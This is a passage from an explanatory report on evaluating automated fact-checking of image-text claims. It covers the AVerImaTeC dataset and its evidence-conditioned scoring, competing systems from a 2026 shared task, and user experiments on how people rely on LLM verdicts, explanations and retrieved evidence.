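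A careful reader could see from the empty searches that nothing supported the verdict and reject it. But the report didn't show that DEFAME had skipped the sites with the answer, so the reader might conclude that no answer existed. A list of excluded sites and discarded pages would show the reader where to look next.

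## Scoring evidence as well as verdicts in AVerImaTeC

Most tests of fact-checking systems score only whether the verdicts are correct, not the evidence behind them. AgentFact got full credit for rejecting the supposed execution photograph, although its first two citations did not show that the claim was false.

Counting correct verdicts is even more misleading when most claims in the test have the same answer. Fact-checkers mostly write about claims that turn out to be false, so datasets built from their articles contain few true ones. In one set of 152 such claims, 92.8% are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would be right that often without looking at the image or searching the web.

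Those 152 claims come from the AVerImaTeC dataset, introduced in *AVERIMATEC* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2025). Annotators recorded the evidence needed to judge each claim, and a system gets credit for a correct verdict only if it also finds enough of that evidence.

### From a fact-check to questions and answers

AVerImaTeC contains 1,297 real-world image-text claims taken from 2,353 fact-checking articles. Annotators prepared each claim in up to five steps, and no annotator worked on the same claim twice.

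1. One annotator extracts the claim and adds any context needed to understand it without the article. Opinions and claims with doctored images are left out.
2. Another annotator turns the article's reasoning into questions and answers, gives a web address for each answer that relies on an outside source, and chooses a provisional verdict.
3. A third annotator, who has not seen the article, gives a verdict and a written justification from the questions and answers alone.
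4. If the two verdicts differ, an annotator adds or revises questions and answers.
5. A new annotator judges the revised set. If the verdicts still differ, the claim is discarded.

The third and fifth steps are quality control. In both, a person must rely only on the evidence, so they are in nearly the same position as the reader of an inspectable system.

One claim, from Facebook in August 2020, reads "Kamala Harris with her parents and she is not a black American". The first answer is that the photograph dates from 2016, and the second is that Harris's mother died in 2009. Neither refutes the claim alone, but together they show that the photograph can't show Harris with both parents. A third answer identifies the couple as supporters at a gala, and two more cover Harris's Jamaican and Indian parentage.

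Each claim has 2.92 questions on average, and 62.5% of the questions concern an image. Answers can also be images, but only 1.6% are. The four verdicts are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting/cherry-picking. The last covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are true but misleading.

| Part of the dataset | Claims | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting/cherry-picking |
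|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 793 | 1.6% | 95.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Development (for tuning) | 152 | 2.6% | 92.8% | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Test | 352 | 13.9% | 78.1% | 6.0% | 2.0% |

To measure agreement, a different group of annotators repeated the work on 100 claims, starting from the second step. Their verdicts matched the originals with a free-marginal kappa of 0.742. This statistic corrects for chance by treating the four labels as equally likely:

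kappa = (agreement − 1/4) ÷ (1 − 1/4).

This result means that annotators gave the same verdict on about 81% of claims. Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for how common each label is, was only 0.450. If both figures describe the same verdicts, annotators would have agreed on roughly 65% of claims by chance, because so many claims are refuted.

The new questions and answers covered 74.7% of the original ones, so a careful person can miss about a quarter of the reference evidence. This may often happen because they reach the verdict in another valid way.

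### Evidence that postdates the claim

A false claim about a photograph usually spreads before anyone has debunked it. If a test lets a system read pages published after the claim, the system may find the fact-check, or a news report repeating it, and copy the answer. AVerImaTeC excludes this later evidence, and its annotators used a search page that returned only results from before the claim.

The limit is approximate. For about 5% of claims, the exact date was unavailable, so Cao and colleagues used the date of the fact-check, which may be a few days later. They used Google and a software tool to estimate when web pages were published.

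A date limit on searches also can't remove what a model learned in training. The test claims are the newest in the dataset, running from July 2023 to March 2025, but most predate the newest models' training cutoffs. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose winning system used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with training data ending in January 2025. The system scored 53% on the 330 test claims from before that date and 73% on the 22 from after it. Memorised fact-checks should have made the score higher on the earlier claims, but 22 later claims are too few to rule out memorisation.

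A tool for readers can include pages published after a rumour began, but it should show their dates because those pages may only be repeating the rumour.

### When a verdict counts

AVerImaTeC has four scores.

- The question score is the share of the reference questions that the system's own questions match. It has no effect on the other scores.
- The evidence score is the share of the reference evidence that the system found. Each reference question and answer becomes a short statement, such as "this image was published in 2016", and a language model judges whether the system's evidence covers it. If the statement involves an image, the model also rates the similarity of the system's image and the reference image from 0 to 10. A rating below 8 cancels the match.
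- A verdict counts only if it is right and the claim's evidence score reaches 0.3.
- The justification score compares the system's written explanation with the annotator's. It is zero when the evidence score is below 0.3.

The threshold is low. Test claims average about three reference statements, and when there are three, a system needs to find only one. The Harris claim has five, so a system needs two. It could meet the threshold with the two about her parentage without telling the reader anything about who is in the photograph.

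The following example is invented. A system judges ten claims and answers "refuted" every time.

| Claim | Correct verdict | Reference statements found | Evidence score | Right verdict? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuted | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Refuted | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Refuted | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Refuted | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | Yes | Yes |
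| 5 | Refuted | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| 6 | Refuted | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | Yes | No |
| 7 | Refuted | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | Yes | No |
| 8 | Refuted | 0 of 2 | 0.00 | Yes | No |
| 9 | Supported | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | No | No |
| 10 | Not enough evidence | 0 of 2 | 0.00 | No | No |

Suppose a system gets eight of ten verdicts right but has enough evidence for only four of those eight. Its plain accuracy is 80%, but its evidence-conditioned accuracy is 40%. A second system that gets six verdicts right, all with enough evidence, scores 60% on both measures, so it ranks below the first on plain accuracy and above it on the conditioned score.

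Claim 9 matters for error correction because its verdict is wrong but its evidence is good, so a reader has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. On claim 10, the reader has no useful evidence for checking the verdict, yet both claims score zero.

The gap is just as large for real systems. *Take It All* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system, ADA-AGGR, gave the right verdict on 90.1% of the development claims, slightly below what always answering "refuted" would score, but only 44.7% of its verdicts counted. *REVEAL* (Tariq and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) reports corresponding figures of 73% and 30.3% for the system of the same name.

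### Three designs in the 2026 competition

Six teams entered the final test. The organisers gave them a stored collection of web pages and images so that they would not have to pay for searches. The collection averaged more than 2,000 web addresses per test claim, including the pages the annotators had used and many distractors. Teams could also run their own searches. Since the right pages were already in the collection, finding evidence was probably easier than on the open web.

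| System | Main model | Evidence score | Verdicts that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.536 | 54.6% |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.463 | 53.7% |
| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 | 0.325 | 34.7% |
| XxP | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.270 | 25.6% |
| REVEAL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.277 | 23.6% |
| Organisers' baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.171 | 11.4% |

The two Qwen models are much smaller than the models ranked above them, so the ranking doesn't show which design is best. HUMANE's advantage came partly from downloading pages more thoroughly. Many entries in the collection were empty or held only menus and cookie notices. The team downloaded the pages again with better software and gained 24.4% more text about the claims' wording and 15.7% more about their images.

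AIC CTU, described in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2026), is the simplest of the three designs. It retrieves seven passages related to the claim's text and up to nine pages from a reverse image search, and numbers them. One call to the model then produces the evidence, verdict and justification, with a source number for each piece of evidence. The call costs $0.013 on average, not counting searches and downloads.

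This design makes it hard to tell whether the evidence produced the verdict. Cao and colleagues, who organised the competition, point out that when a model writes questions and answers in one step, the answers may come from its training instead of the sources. AIC CTU's model also never sees the pictures included in its evidence. It reads the text of a page and is told that a similar image appeared there. The program attaches the image to the evidence afterwards, so the image can't have influenced the verdict.

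REVEAL searches repeatedly. It asks a question, retrieves evidence, summarises it and uses the summary to choose the next question, stopping early if it finds a clear refutation. Complex claims take about three minutes. Tariq and Kementchedjhieva noticed that claims and rebuttals use different words, so they also search for the claim with terms such as "hoax" and "false" added. Each page gets a score from every search that finds it:

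page score = sum of [search weight ÷ (60 + the page's rank in that search)].

The debunking search has a weight of 3, and the search using the claim's own wording has a weight of 1.5. A page ranked tenth in the debunking search gets 3 ÷ 70, or 0.043, while a page ranked first in the search using the claim's wording gets 1.5 ÷ 61, or 0.025.

Searching for refutations makes true claims look doubtful. One claim said that a Finnish boulder had stood on another rock for 11,000 years. REVEAL answered "refuted" after finding a page that gave 11,500 years. On the test set, none of its verdicts on the roughly 49 supported claims counted, compared with 24% of those from XxP, which uses a model of similar size. Users would also see one-sided evidence without knowing that the search had been designed to find it.

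XxP, from Berlin, uses the claim's image to write questions and find relevant passages, but retrieves no images as evidence (Tsoneva, Feig and colleagues, 2026, *Selective Multimodal Retrieval for Automated Verification of Image–Text Claims*). The model receives the claim, its image and the retrieved text when it chooses a verdict. Tsoneva and colleagues expected text to be more reliable than retrieved images, but did not run a version with retrieved images to check.

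All the systems did badly on claims without enough evidence. The winner scored zero on them and no team exceeded 14%, although the baseline reached 19%. The scoring may be partly responsible, because a system that reports finding nothing will usually match few reference statements. When Cao and colleagues supplied the reference evidence, four combinations of models recognised between 52% and 90% of these claims.

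### What the evidence score misses

Evidence-conditioned accuracy requires a correct verdict and good evidence, but the verdict need not be based on that evidence. The invented system ignored its evidence and still scored 40%. In the competition, HUMANE received credit for 57% of the refuted claims, which make up 78.1% of the test. A program that displayed HUMANE's evidence but always answered "refuted" would therefore score at least 0.57 × 0.781, or about 44%, enough for third place. Ullrich and Drchal also warn that because so many claims are refuted, the score is a poor guide to real use.

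The score can also be too harsh. Tariq and Kementchedjhieva object that the score counts a correct verdict as a failure when the system inferred it from partial evidence. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evidence gets a low score if it differs from what the annotators recorded.

Wording and format also affect the result. On the development claims, 31% of the verdicts from Ullrich and Drchal's system counted when they submitted only its answers. This rose to 39% when they added the question to each answer, and a picture where relevant.

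The organisers had members of five teams rate samples of evidence from 0 to 5 for how fully it covered the reference evidence. Two people's ratings correlated at 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement, but people's ratings correlated with the automatic score at only 0.31. For HUMANE, the correlation with the automatic score was 0.06. HUMANE submitted only text, while some reference evidence included the claim's own image. Raters often thought repeating the image was unnecessary, but leaving it out lowered the automatic score.

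Raters also gave AIC CTU's evidence an average of 3.84, close to HUMANE's 4.0, although AIC CTU's automatic score was much lower. The organisers spread the samples evenly across the range of automatic scores, so these averages may not represent each system's usual output. Still, small differences in the evidence score probably mean little.

### Whether images help as evidence

A system can use an image as the starting point for a search or as evidence that the model examines when it chooses a verdict. The first use is clearly important. Fact-checkers used reverse image search for 67.3% of the test claims. When Upravitelev and colleagues removed the search that combined the claim's image with its text, the share of verdicts that counted fell from 33.6% to 11.8% in one version of their system.

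The evidence for the second use is mixed. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* tests four models on text claims from MOCHEG. Each model receives the text evidence journalists used, either alone, with an image the journalists used, or with an image found by a search program.

| Model | Text only | With the journalists' image | With a retrieved image | Best choice for each claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
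| Qwen2-VL | 50.9% | 50.6% | 49.0% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 49.6% | 46.2% | 41.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 63.5% | 63.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | 62.0% | 59.6% | 69.2% |

Images lowered accuracy for every model, and retrieved images lowered it more than the journalists' own. The last column counts a claim as correct if any version gave the right verdict. This is an upper limit that no real system could be sure of reaching, and it overstates the value of images because it also counts lucky guesses.

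The average effect combines gains on some claims with losses on others. On a separate set of claims, adding an image corrected 51 of GPT-4o's verdicts and made 61 correct ones wrong. Annotators judged 80 of these 112 images unnecessary because they repeated the text or were irrelevant, for example a portrait of someone named in the claim. The other 32 contained information that the text lacked. For one claim about a line by the mayor in *The Simpsons*, the image was a captioned frame from the episode, while the text evidence was about the mayor of Austin, Texas.

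In the paper's own system, one model assesses in writing whether the image is needed before another gives the verdict. With retrieved evidence, this raised accuracy from 47.7% to 54.6%. Passing on only a label, "necessary" or "unnecessary", raised it to 51.7%, and removing the images judged unnecessary raised it to 49.2%. The label therefore accounts for more than half of the gain, and the written reasons for the rest.

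These results may not carry over to image-text claims, where the photograph must also be checked, but fine visual detail seems to matter little there too. When Upravitelev and colleagues shrank every image to one-eighth of its size, the share of verdicts that counted fell only from 33.6% to 33.1%, although plain accuracy fell from 71.1% to 64.5%.

Signs of tampering in an image's pixels are another kind of visual evidence. In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) gave a fact-checking system the output of a deepfake detector, a program that looks for signs that an image is synthetic or altered. The system's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.81 to 0.74 on one dataset and from 0.55 to 0.51 on another, even though the second contains many manipulated faces.

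Sagar and colleagues attribute the drop to the detector often answering "real" when the claim was false. An out-of-context photograph is real, so the detector can be right about the image and still push the system towards the wrong verdict on the claim. A label such as "authentic image" next to a false caption might mislead a reader in the same way, though they did not test this on people.

### How much to show a reader

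AVerImaTeC's scoring encourages systems to show too much. A system may submit up to ten pieces of evidence per claim, and irrelevant ones cost nothing. HUMANE submitted an average of 10.0 and AIC CTU 9.78, although the annotators usually needed about three questions and answers. A score that also protected readers' time would include precision:

evidence precision = useful items shown ÷ all items shown.

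If one system shows three useful items and another shows the same three among ten, both can have an evidence score of 1, but the first has a precision of 100% and the second 30%. In the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile, the seven extra items add reading time without helping the reader settle any more claims.

A better display would start with the few items that settle the claim and keep the rest one click away. It should also put the strongest evidence against the verdict near the top, because a short list of only supporting items would hide the system's mistakes. When the verdict depends on combining facts, as in the Harris claim, the display needs to show those facts together.

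Images are worth showing when the reader has to compare them. For an out-of-context image, the most useful comparison is usually an earlier copy, shown beside the claim's version with its original caption and date. Portraits and loosely related pictures can be left out. But an image that doesn't help the model may still help the reader, as the article's own photograph would have when DEFAME made its mistake about the officers' spouses' club.

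## A 2023 experiment comparing retrieved passages with model explanations

Reader tests of SNIFFER and MAD-Sherlock showed that written explanations of image-text claims persuade people, but neither test included a group that read the evidence itself. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared reading explanations with reading the evidence, using text claims.

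They recruited 80 crowdworkers, 16 for each of five conditions. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia in order to fool others. Si and colleagues drew 200 of them at random, half true and half false, and kept to claims that take at least two Wikipedia sentences to verify. One true example is that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Each participant judged 20 claims with one of these kinds of help:

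- **Claim only:** nothing else.
- **Passages:** the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, averaging 188 words each.
- **Explanation:** a short paragraph by ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) that gave a verdict and reasons for it.
- **Two-sided explanation:** one ChatGPT paragraph arguing that the claim was true, beside another arguing that it was false.
- **Passages and explanation:** both together, with citations linking the explanation to the passages.

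ChatGPT wrote every explanation from the same ten passages, so every group that received help depended on the same search. That search found all the sentences needed to check 81.5% of the claims. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly with the passages, compared with 59.5% without them.

### The same average with different mistakes

People who saw only the claim judged it correctly 59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% with retrieved passages and 74% with model explanations, but the difference between those two was not significant. People took 1.01 minutes per claim with explanations and 2.53 minutes with passages, so explanations look like the better tool on these figures.

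The results differ when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's explanation gave the right verdict. The overall figure for two-sided explanations is an estimate from the other two columns.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
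| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | about 69% |

People who read explanations had an overreliance rate of 65% and an underreliance rate of 13%. When the explanation was wrong, they did 14 points worse than people who had no help.

In 1,000 such claims, ChatGPT would be right on 780 and wrong on 220. Readers given explanations would make about 60 fewer mistakes than readers given passages on the claims ChatGPT got right, and about 40 more on the claims it got wrong. These effects nearly cancel, so the averages look alike. Readers given explanations also scored below ChatGPT's 78%, so they would have done better by copying its verdict every time.

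Passages didn't help people much in catching ChatGPT's errors either. They raised accuracy by 18 points on the claims ChatGPT got right, but by only five on the claims it got wrong. The five-point gain could easily be chance, since there were only about 70 judgments per condition on those claims. The shared search is a likely reason passages helped so little, because people did worse when it had missed some of the sentences they needed. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, the main advantage of passages over explanations was that they did less harm.

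Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Si and colleagues give only approximate figures for these ratings, but conclude that people were overconfident in their wrong judgments. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) found that wrong labels from a language model also misled crowd workers, but that the workers reported lower confidence when they made mistakes by relying on the model.

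### How an explanation can replace reading

People who followed wrong explanations often explained their decisions by writing that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Others knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which ones needed more care.

The ten passages came to nearly 1,900 words. Reading them all in two and a half minutes would mean reading about 740 words a minute, so most people must have skimmed for the relevant lines. An explanation instead gives readers a few selected facts, sometimes as quotations, along with the conclusion to draw. Readers can feel that they have already seen the evidence, but they can't tell what the model left out or misread.

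But fluency may not be the whole cause, because the explanation contained ChatGPT's verdict, the passages did not, and no group saw the verdict alone. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the verdict from the explanation. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

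| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often accepted wrong answers in every condition, partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong unaided. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone reduced both overreliance and underreliance, consistent with the argument for inspectability. But adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which removed most of the benefit.

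The explanation may have made people feel they didn't need to look further. When a wrong answer came with sources, 47.1% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 25.6% when it also came with an explanation. People shown an explanation also opened sources slightly less often, but this effect was not significant.

Si and colleagues put the full passages on the screen, so participants didn't have to click. People who saw both the passages and an explanation scored 87% when ChatGPT was right, the same as people who saw only the explanation. Si and colleagues report that adding the passages reduced overreliance on wrong explanations, but that the combination was not significantly better than passages alone. Among people who correctly rejected a wrong explanation, 63.5% gave the passages as their reason, and another 15.9% had noticed ChatGPT contradicting itself.

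Giving people more material also gave them more chances to misread it. ChatGPT correctly wrote that the passages didn't support the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. One participant found only a couple of tours in the passages but still judged the claim true.

### Arguments for both sides

The two-sided explanations were meant to stop people from simply accepting a verdict. Readers saw a case for each answer and had to choose. On claims where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, two-sided explanations raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56%. On claims where it was right, they lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%. Both differences were significant. Two-sided explanations were no better than retrieved passages on either group of claims.

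Showing ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim works when the wrong side is visibly weak. Its case against the Neptune claim was that the planet has 14 known moons, "contradicting the claim that it has more than 13". A reader can reject this without knowing any astronomy, because 14 is more than 13. In 26.9% of the reasons people gave, both sides had reached the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other one. In 41.8%, people compared how convincing the two sides were.

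This fails when the model invents a fact. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins. The supporting and opposing paragraphs both cited Wikipedia, the first for "third" and the second for "fifth". Fifth is correct, but a reader without the passages could only guess which paragraph to believe. A more capable model might contradict itself less often, which would remove one of the clues readers used.

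Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. If *a* is the model's accuracy, two-sided explanations lose 14 points on a share *a* of the claims and gain 21 points on the rest. They therefore raise average accuracy only when

0.21(1 − *a*) > 0.14*a*,

or when the model is right less than 60% of the time. A designer might still accept a lower average if wrong verdicts do enough damage.

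Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found a similar trade-off with difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, where half of the AI's answers were wrong. Their figures imply that people who read an argument for the answer accepted 75% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones, while people who read arguments on both sides accepted 68% and 47%. Accuracy was slightly higher with both sides (60.4% against 58.3%), as the calculation predicts when a model is right half the time. With only 25 people in each group, though, this difference is weak evidence.

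### ChatGPT's fact-checks of news headlines

A much larger experiment tested explanations without retrieved evidence. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (*PNAS*, 2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Within each half, one group saw only the headlines, another also saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, a third could click to see them, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by people.

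DeVerna and colleagues simply asked ChatGPT (again GPT-3.5) whether each headline was likely to be true. It correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain answers for the other two. It did far worse on the true headlines, labeling three as true and four as false and giving uncertain answers for the other 13. The researchers suggest that the true stories may have been too recent for its training data.

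The researchers measured discernment as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. This differs from the switching measure used earlier for SNIFFER. Seeing ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered discernment by 4.5 points, which was not significant. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a human author, because the human fact-checks were always right and also described the publisher's reputation, and the researchers added the group that saw them about a year later.

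The effects of ChatGPT's verdicts depended on the headline. The table shows changes in percentage points compared with people who saw no fact-check. A dash means the researchers report no significant change.

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Belief | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | – | +11.1 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | – | – |
| True | False | 4 | −12.8 | – |
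| False | False | 18 | – | – |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |

The last row matters for any system with a "not enough evidence" verdict. ChatGPT's unsure answers often began with words like "It is possible that", which readers may have taken as partial confirmation. Two headlines are too few to establish a general effect, but designers should test how readers interpret an uncertain verdict before assuming it is harmless.

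When people could choose whether to see a fact-check, they opened one for slightly more than half of the headlines. When ChatGPT had correctly called a false headline false, people who opened the fact-check were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't. Because people chose which fact-checks to open, this difference doesn't show that the fact-checks caused the belief. People may have looked up headlines they already believed and then ignored the answer. If so, they don't necessarily focus their checking on the claims they doubt.

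### Which findings may outlast the models of 2023

Both experiments tested text claims. DeVerna and colleagues showed images with their headlines, but ChatGPT judged only the words. Comparing a photograph with an earlier copy may be much quicker than reading ten paragraphs, so retrieved evidence could have a larger advantage for image-text claims than it did here.

The near-tie between passages and explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment depends on GPT-3.5's error rate. Using the accuracy figures in their table, explanations give a higher average than passages when

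0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*) > 0.79*a* + 0.54(1 − *a*),

which is when the model is right more than about 70% of the time. If it were right on 95% of claims and readers behaved the same way, explanations would give about 84% accuracy and passages about 78%. The poor average result in the headline experiment also depends on the model, since ChatGPT gave a clear and correct verdict on only three of the 20 true headlines. A system that searches the web would probably do better.

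Readers' tendency to accept wrong explanations has since appeared with a newer model. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had three retrieved paragraphs, and the third had an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Average accuracy again did not differ significantly between the groups. The rates of overreliance and underreliance below follow from the reported averages.

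| What people saw | Time per answer | Accuracy | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | about 26% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | about 19% | about 16% |
| Explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | about 60% | about 2% |

The model's own answers were all correct, so Irons and colleagues had it write plausible wrong ones and then prompted it to justify them. It sometimes explained instead why an answer was wrong, but the prompt probably made the explanations more misleading than they would be in ordinary use. For short answers, such as where a study took place, the type of help made no significant difference to accuracy, but for lists and summaries, people given explanations were significantly less accurate than people given the whole article.

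## A 2026 experiment that placed evidence beside the verdict

Participants in the 2023 experiment had nearly 1,900 words of passages to read for each claim, and people who get links instead seldom open them. In their 2026 experiment, Warren and colleagues made checking much easier by pairing each verdict with two short documents that opened inside the page with a click.

### Eight claims and their verdicts

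Warren and colleagues recruited 208 native English speakers online and showed them the same eight text claims in random order. The claims came from DRUID, a dataset that pairs claims reviewed by professional fact-checkers with related web documents. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available language model, judged each claim using two of these documents. The researchers picked claims so that half of the model's verdicts were right and half wrong.

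| Claim | Verdict | Certainty | What the documents showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% of Americans and 82% of gun owners support background checks for all gun buyers | True (right) | 76% | A poll found these figures |
| A satanic-themed hotel is opening in Texas | False (right) | 67% | The pictures of it were AI-generated |
| A scone can equal a third of one's recommended daily calories | True (right) | 35% | The largest scone in a survey did |
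| A windmill could spin until it falls apart and never generate the energy used to build it | False (right) | 31% | A well-placed one can repay the energy within three years |
| All tea bags contain harmful microplastics | True (wrong) | 73% | Some brands use no plastic |
| Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland | False (wrong) | 78% | Woodland figures supported the claim |
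| Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain without a rainbow armband at Euro 2020 | True (wrong) | 29% | Many other captains wore normal armbands |
| The top issue for college students is the economy | False (wrong) | 49% | It came first in two polls |

(The appendix lists the last verdict as true in one place, but the explanations argue that the claim is false.)

All four wrong verdicts conflict with at least one of the documents shown, so a careful reader could catch every error. However, several documents read like excerpts from published fact-checks, which a system checking a new rumour would not have. The one about Lagan Valley concludes that the claim is "backed by evidence", so a reader only had to compare that conclusion with the verdict.

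The certainty score comes from how the model divides its probability between three labels: true, false and not enough information. Warren and colleagues measure this with entropy,

*u* = −(*P*₁ ln *P*₁ + *P*₂ ln *P*₂ + *P*₃ ln *P*₃),

where each *P* is the probability of one label. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of about 0.39, while three equal probabilities give the maximum, about 1.10. Lower entropy means higher certainty. In this experiment the score was no guide to accuracy, because the researchers chose two right and two wrong verdicts with scores above 50%, and two of each with scores below it.

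### Three kinds of explanation and one decision

Warren and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. For the claim about Ronaldo, they saw the following:

- **No explanation:** one sentence repeating that the system judged the claim true with 29% certainty.
- **Verdict explanation:** an argument that Ronaldo's refusal to wear a different armband at the 2022 World Cup had made him stand out. It also quoted the line about "many other captains", which refutes the claim.
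- **Uncertainty explanation:** a list of the parts of the evidence that had lowered the system's certainty, including that same line.

The model wrote the two longer kinds, and the researchers edited them for length and structure.

The researchers settled on the task after watching five people try early versions and think aloud. The first three had to say whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit, and they concentrated on the documents while paying little attention to the system. The researchers therefore asked participants to imagine that their job was to publish assessments of claims, and to choose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research". Participants had five minutes per claim, after which the documents and explanation disappeared.

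Warren and colleagues also removed the publishers' names from the documents, so that opinions of particular outlets would not affect the results, and told participants to assume that all the documents were reasonably reliable. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether readers can judge a source, which the interviewed fact-checkers considered essential.

### How often people used the verdict

| Group | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened every document |
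|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| Verdict explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Everyone | 73.4% | 35.7% | 64% |

People accepted correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. The overreliance rate, the share of wrong verdicts accepted, was 35.7%. The rate was 65% for people who read ChatGPT's explanations in the 2023 experiment, but the two aren't directly comparable because participants in 2023 had to decide whether a claim was true, so rejecting a wrong verdict meant committing to the opposite answer. In the 2026 experiment, they could reject a wrong verdict by asking for more research.

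People could choose "do more research" without finding an error. Someone who was merely unsure about football would have pressed the same button as someone who spotted the line about the other captains. Warren and colleagues asked in a follow-up question whether the AI was incorrect or more information was needed, but they don't report the answers. The 64.3% of wrong verdicts that people declined to use is therefore an upper limit on how many they recognised as wrong.

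People sent 26.6% of the correct verdicts for more research. This counts as underreliance, but it takes extra time and doesn't put a false assessment into print. It may even have been sensible when the system was only 31% certain. People used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones, although the certainty score could not help them in this experiment. Relying more on high-certainty verdicts would be useful if a real system's certainty tracked its accuracy.

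Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can also see the evidence. The result is compatible with that but too imprecise to establish it. A later version of the paper, in Sun's doctoral thesis, includes a separate test of overreliance. Its figures imply that verdict explanations, compared with no explanation, could plausibly change overreliance by anything from a 5-point decrease to a 13-point increase. When Kim and colleagues added explanations to sources, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 8.7 points, which is well within that range.

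The uncertainty explanations' small effect is more surprising, because for the claims about tea bags, Lagan Valley and Ronaldo they quoted the sentences that showed the verdict was wrong. Participants given these explanations still used 32.1% of the wrong verdicts. Some found the explanations hard to follow, and one called them "very contradictory and confused". Readers may mistake an explanation that lists reasons against the system's own verdict for a malfunction unless it also states that the verdict is probably wrong.

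People still found the explanations more helpful than the bare restatement, rating the uncertainty explanations 3.80 and the verdict explanations 3.88 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.32 for the restatement. A designer who relied on these ratings would conclude that explanations had improved the system, even though people's decisions were much the same.

### Opening the evidence and using it

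Almost two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for all eight claims, and only three never opened any. Participants also reported what they based each decision on, and could choose more than one kind of information. They chose the evidence for 67.8% of decisions, the explanation for 51.8%, the verdict itself for 41.1%, the certainty score for 31.0% and their own knowledge for 20.3%.

Opening a document is easy to record, but it doesn't show that someone read or understood it. People without explanations were much more likely to open every document, yet they reported using the evidence about as often as the other groups and accepted wrong verdicts at a similar rate. One likely reason is that the explanations quoted the relevant passages, so people could see some of the evidence without opening the documents. Fair quotations save time, but people who rely on them see only the passages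 the system selected.

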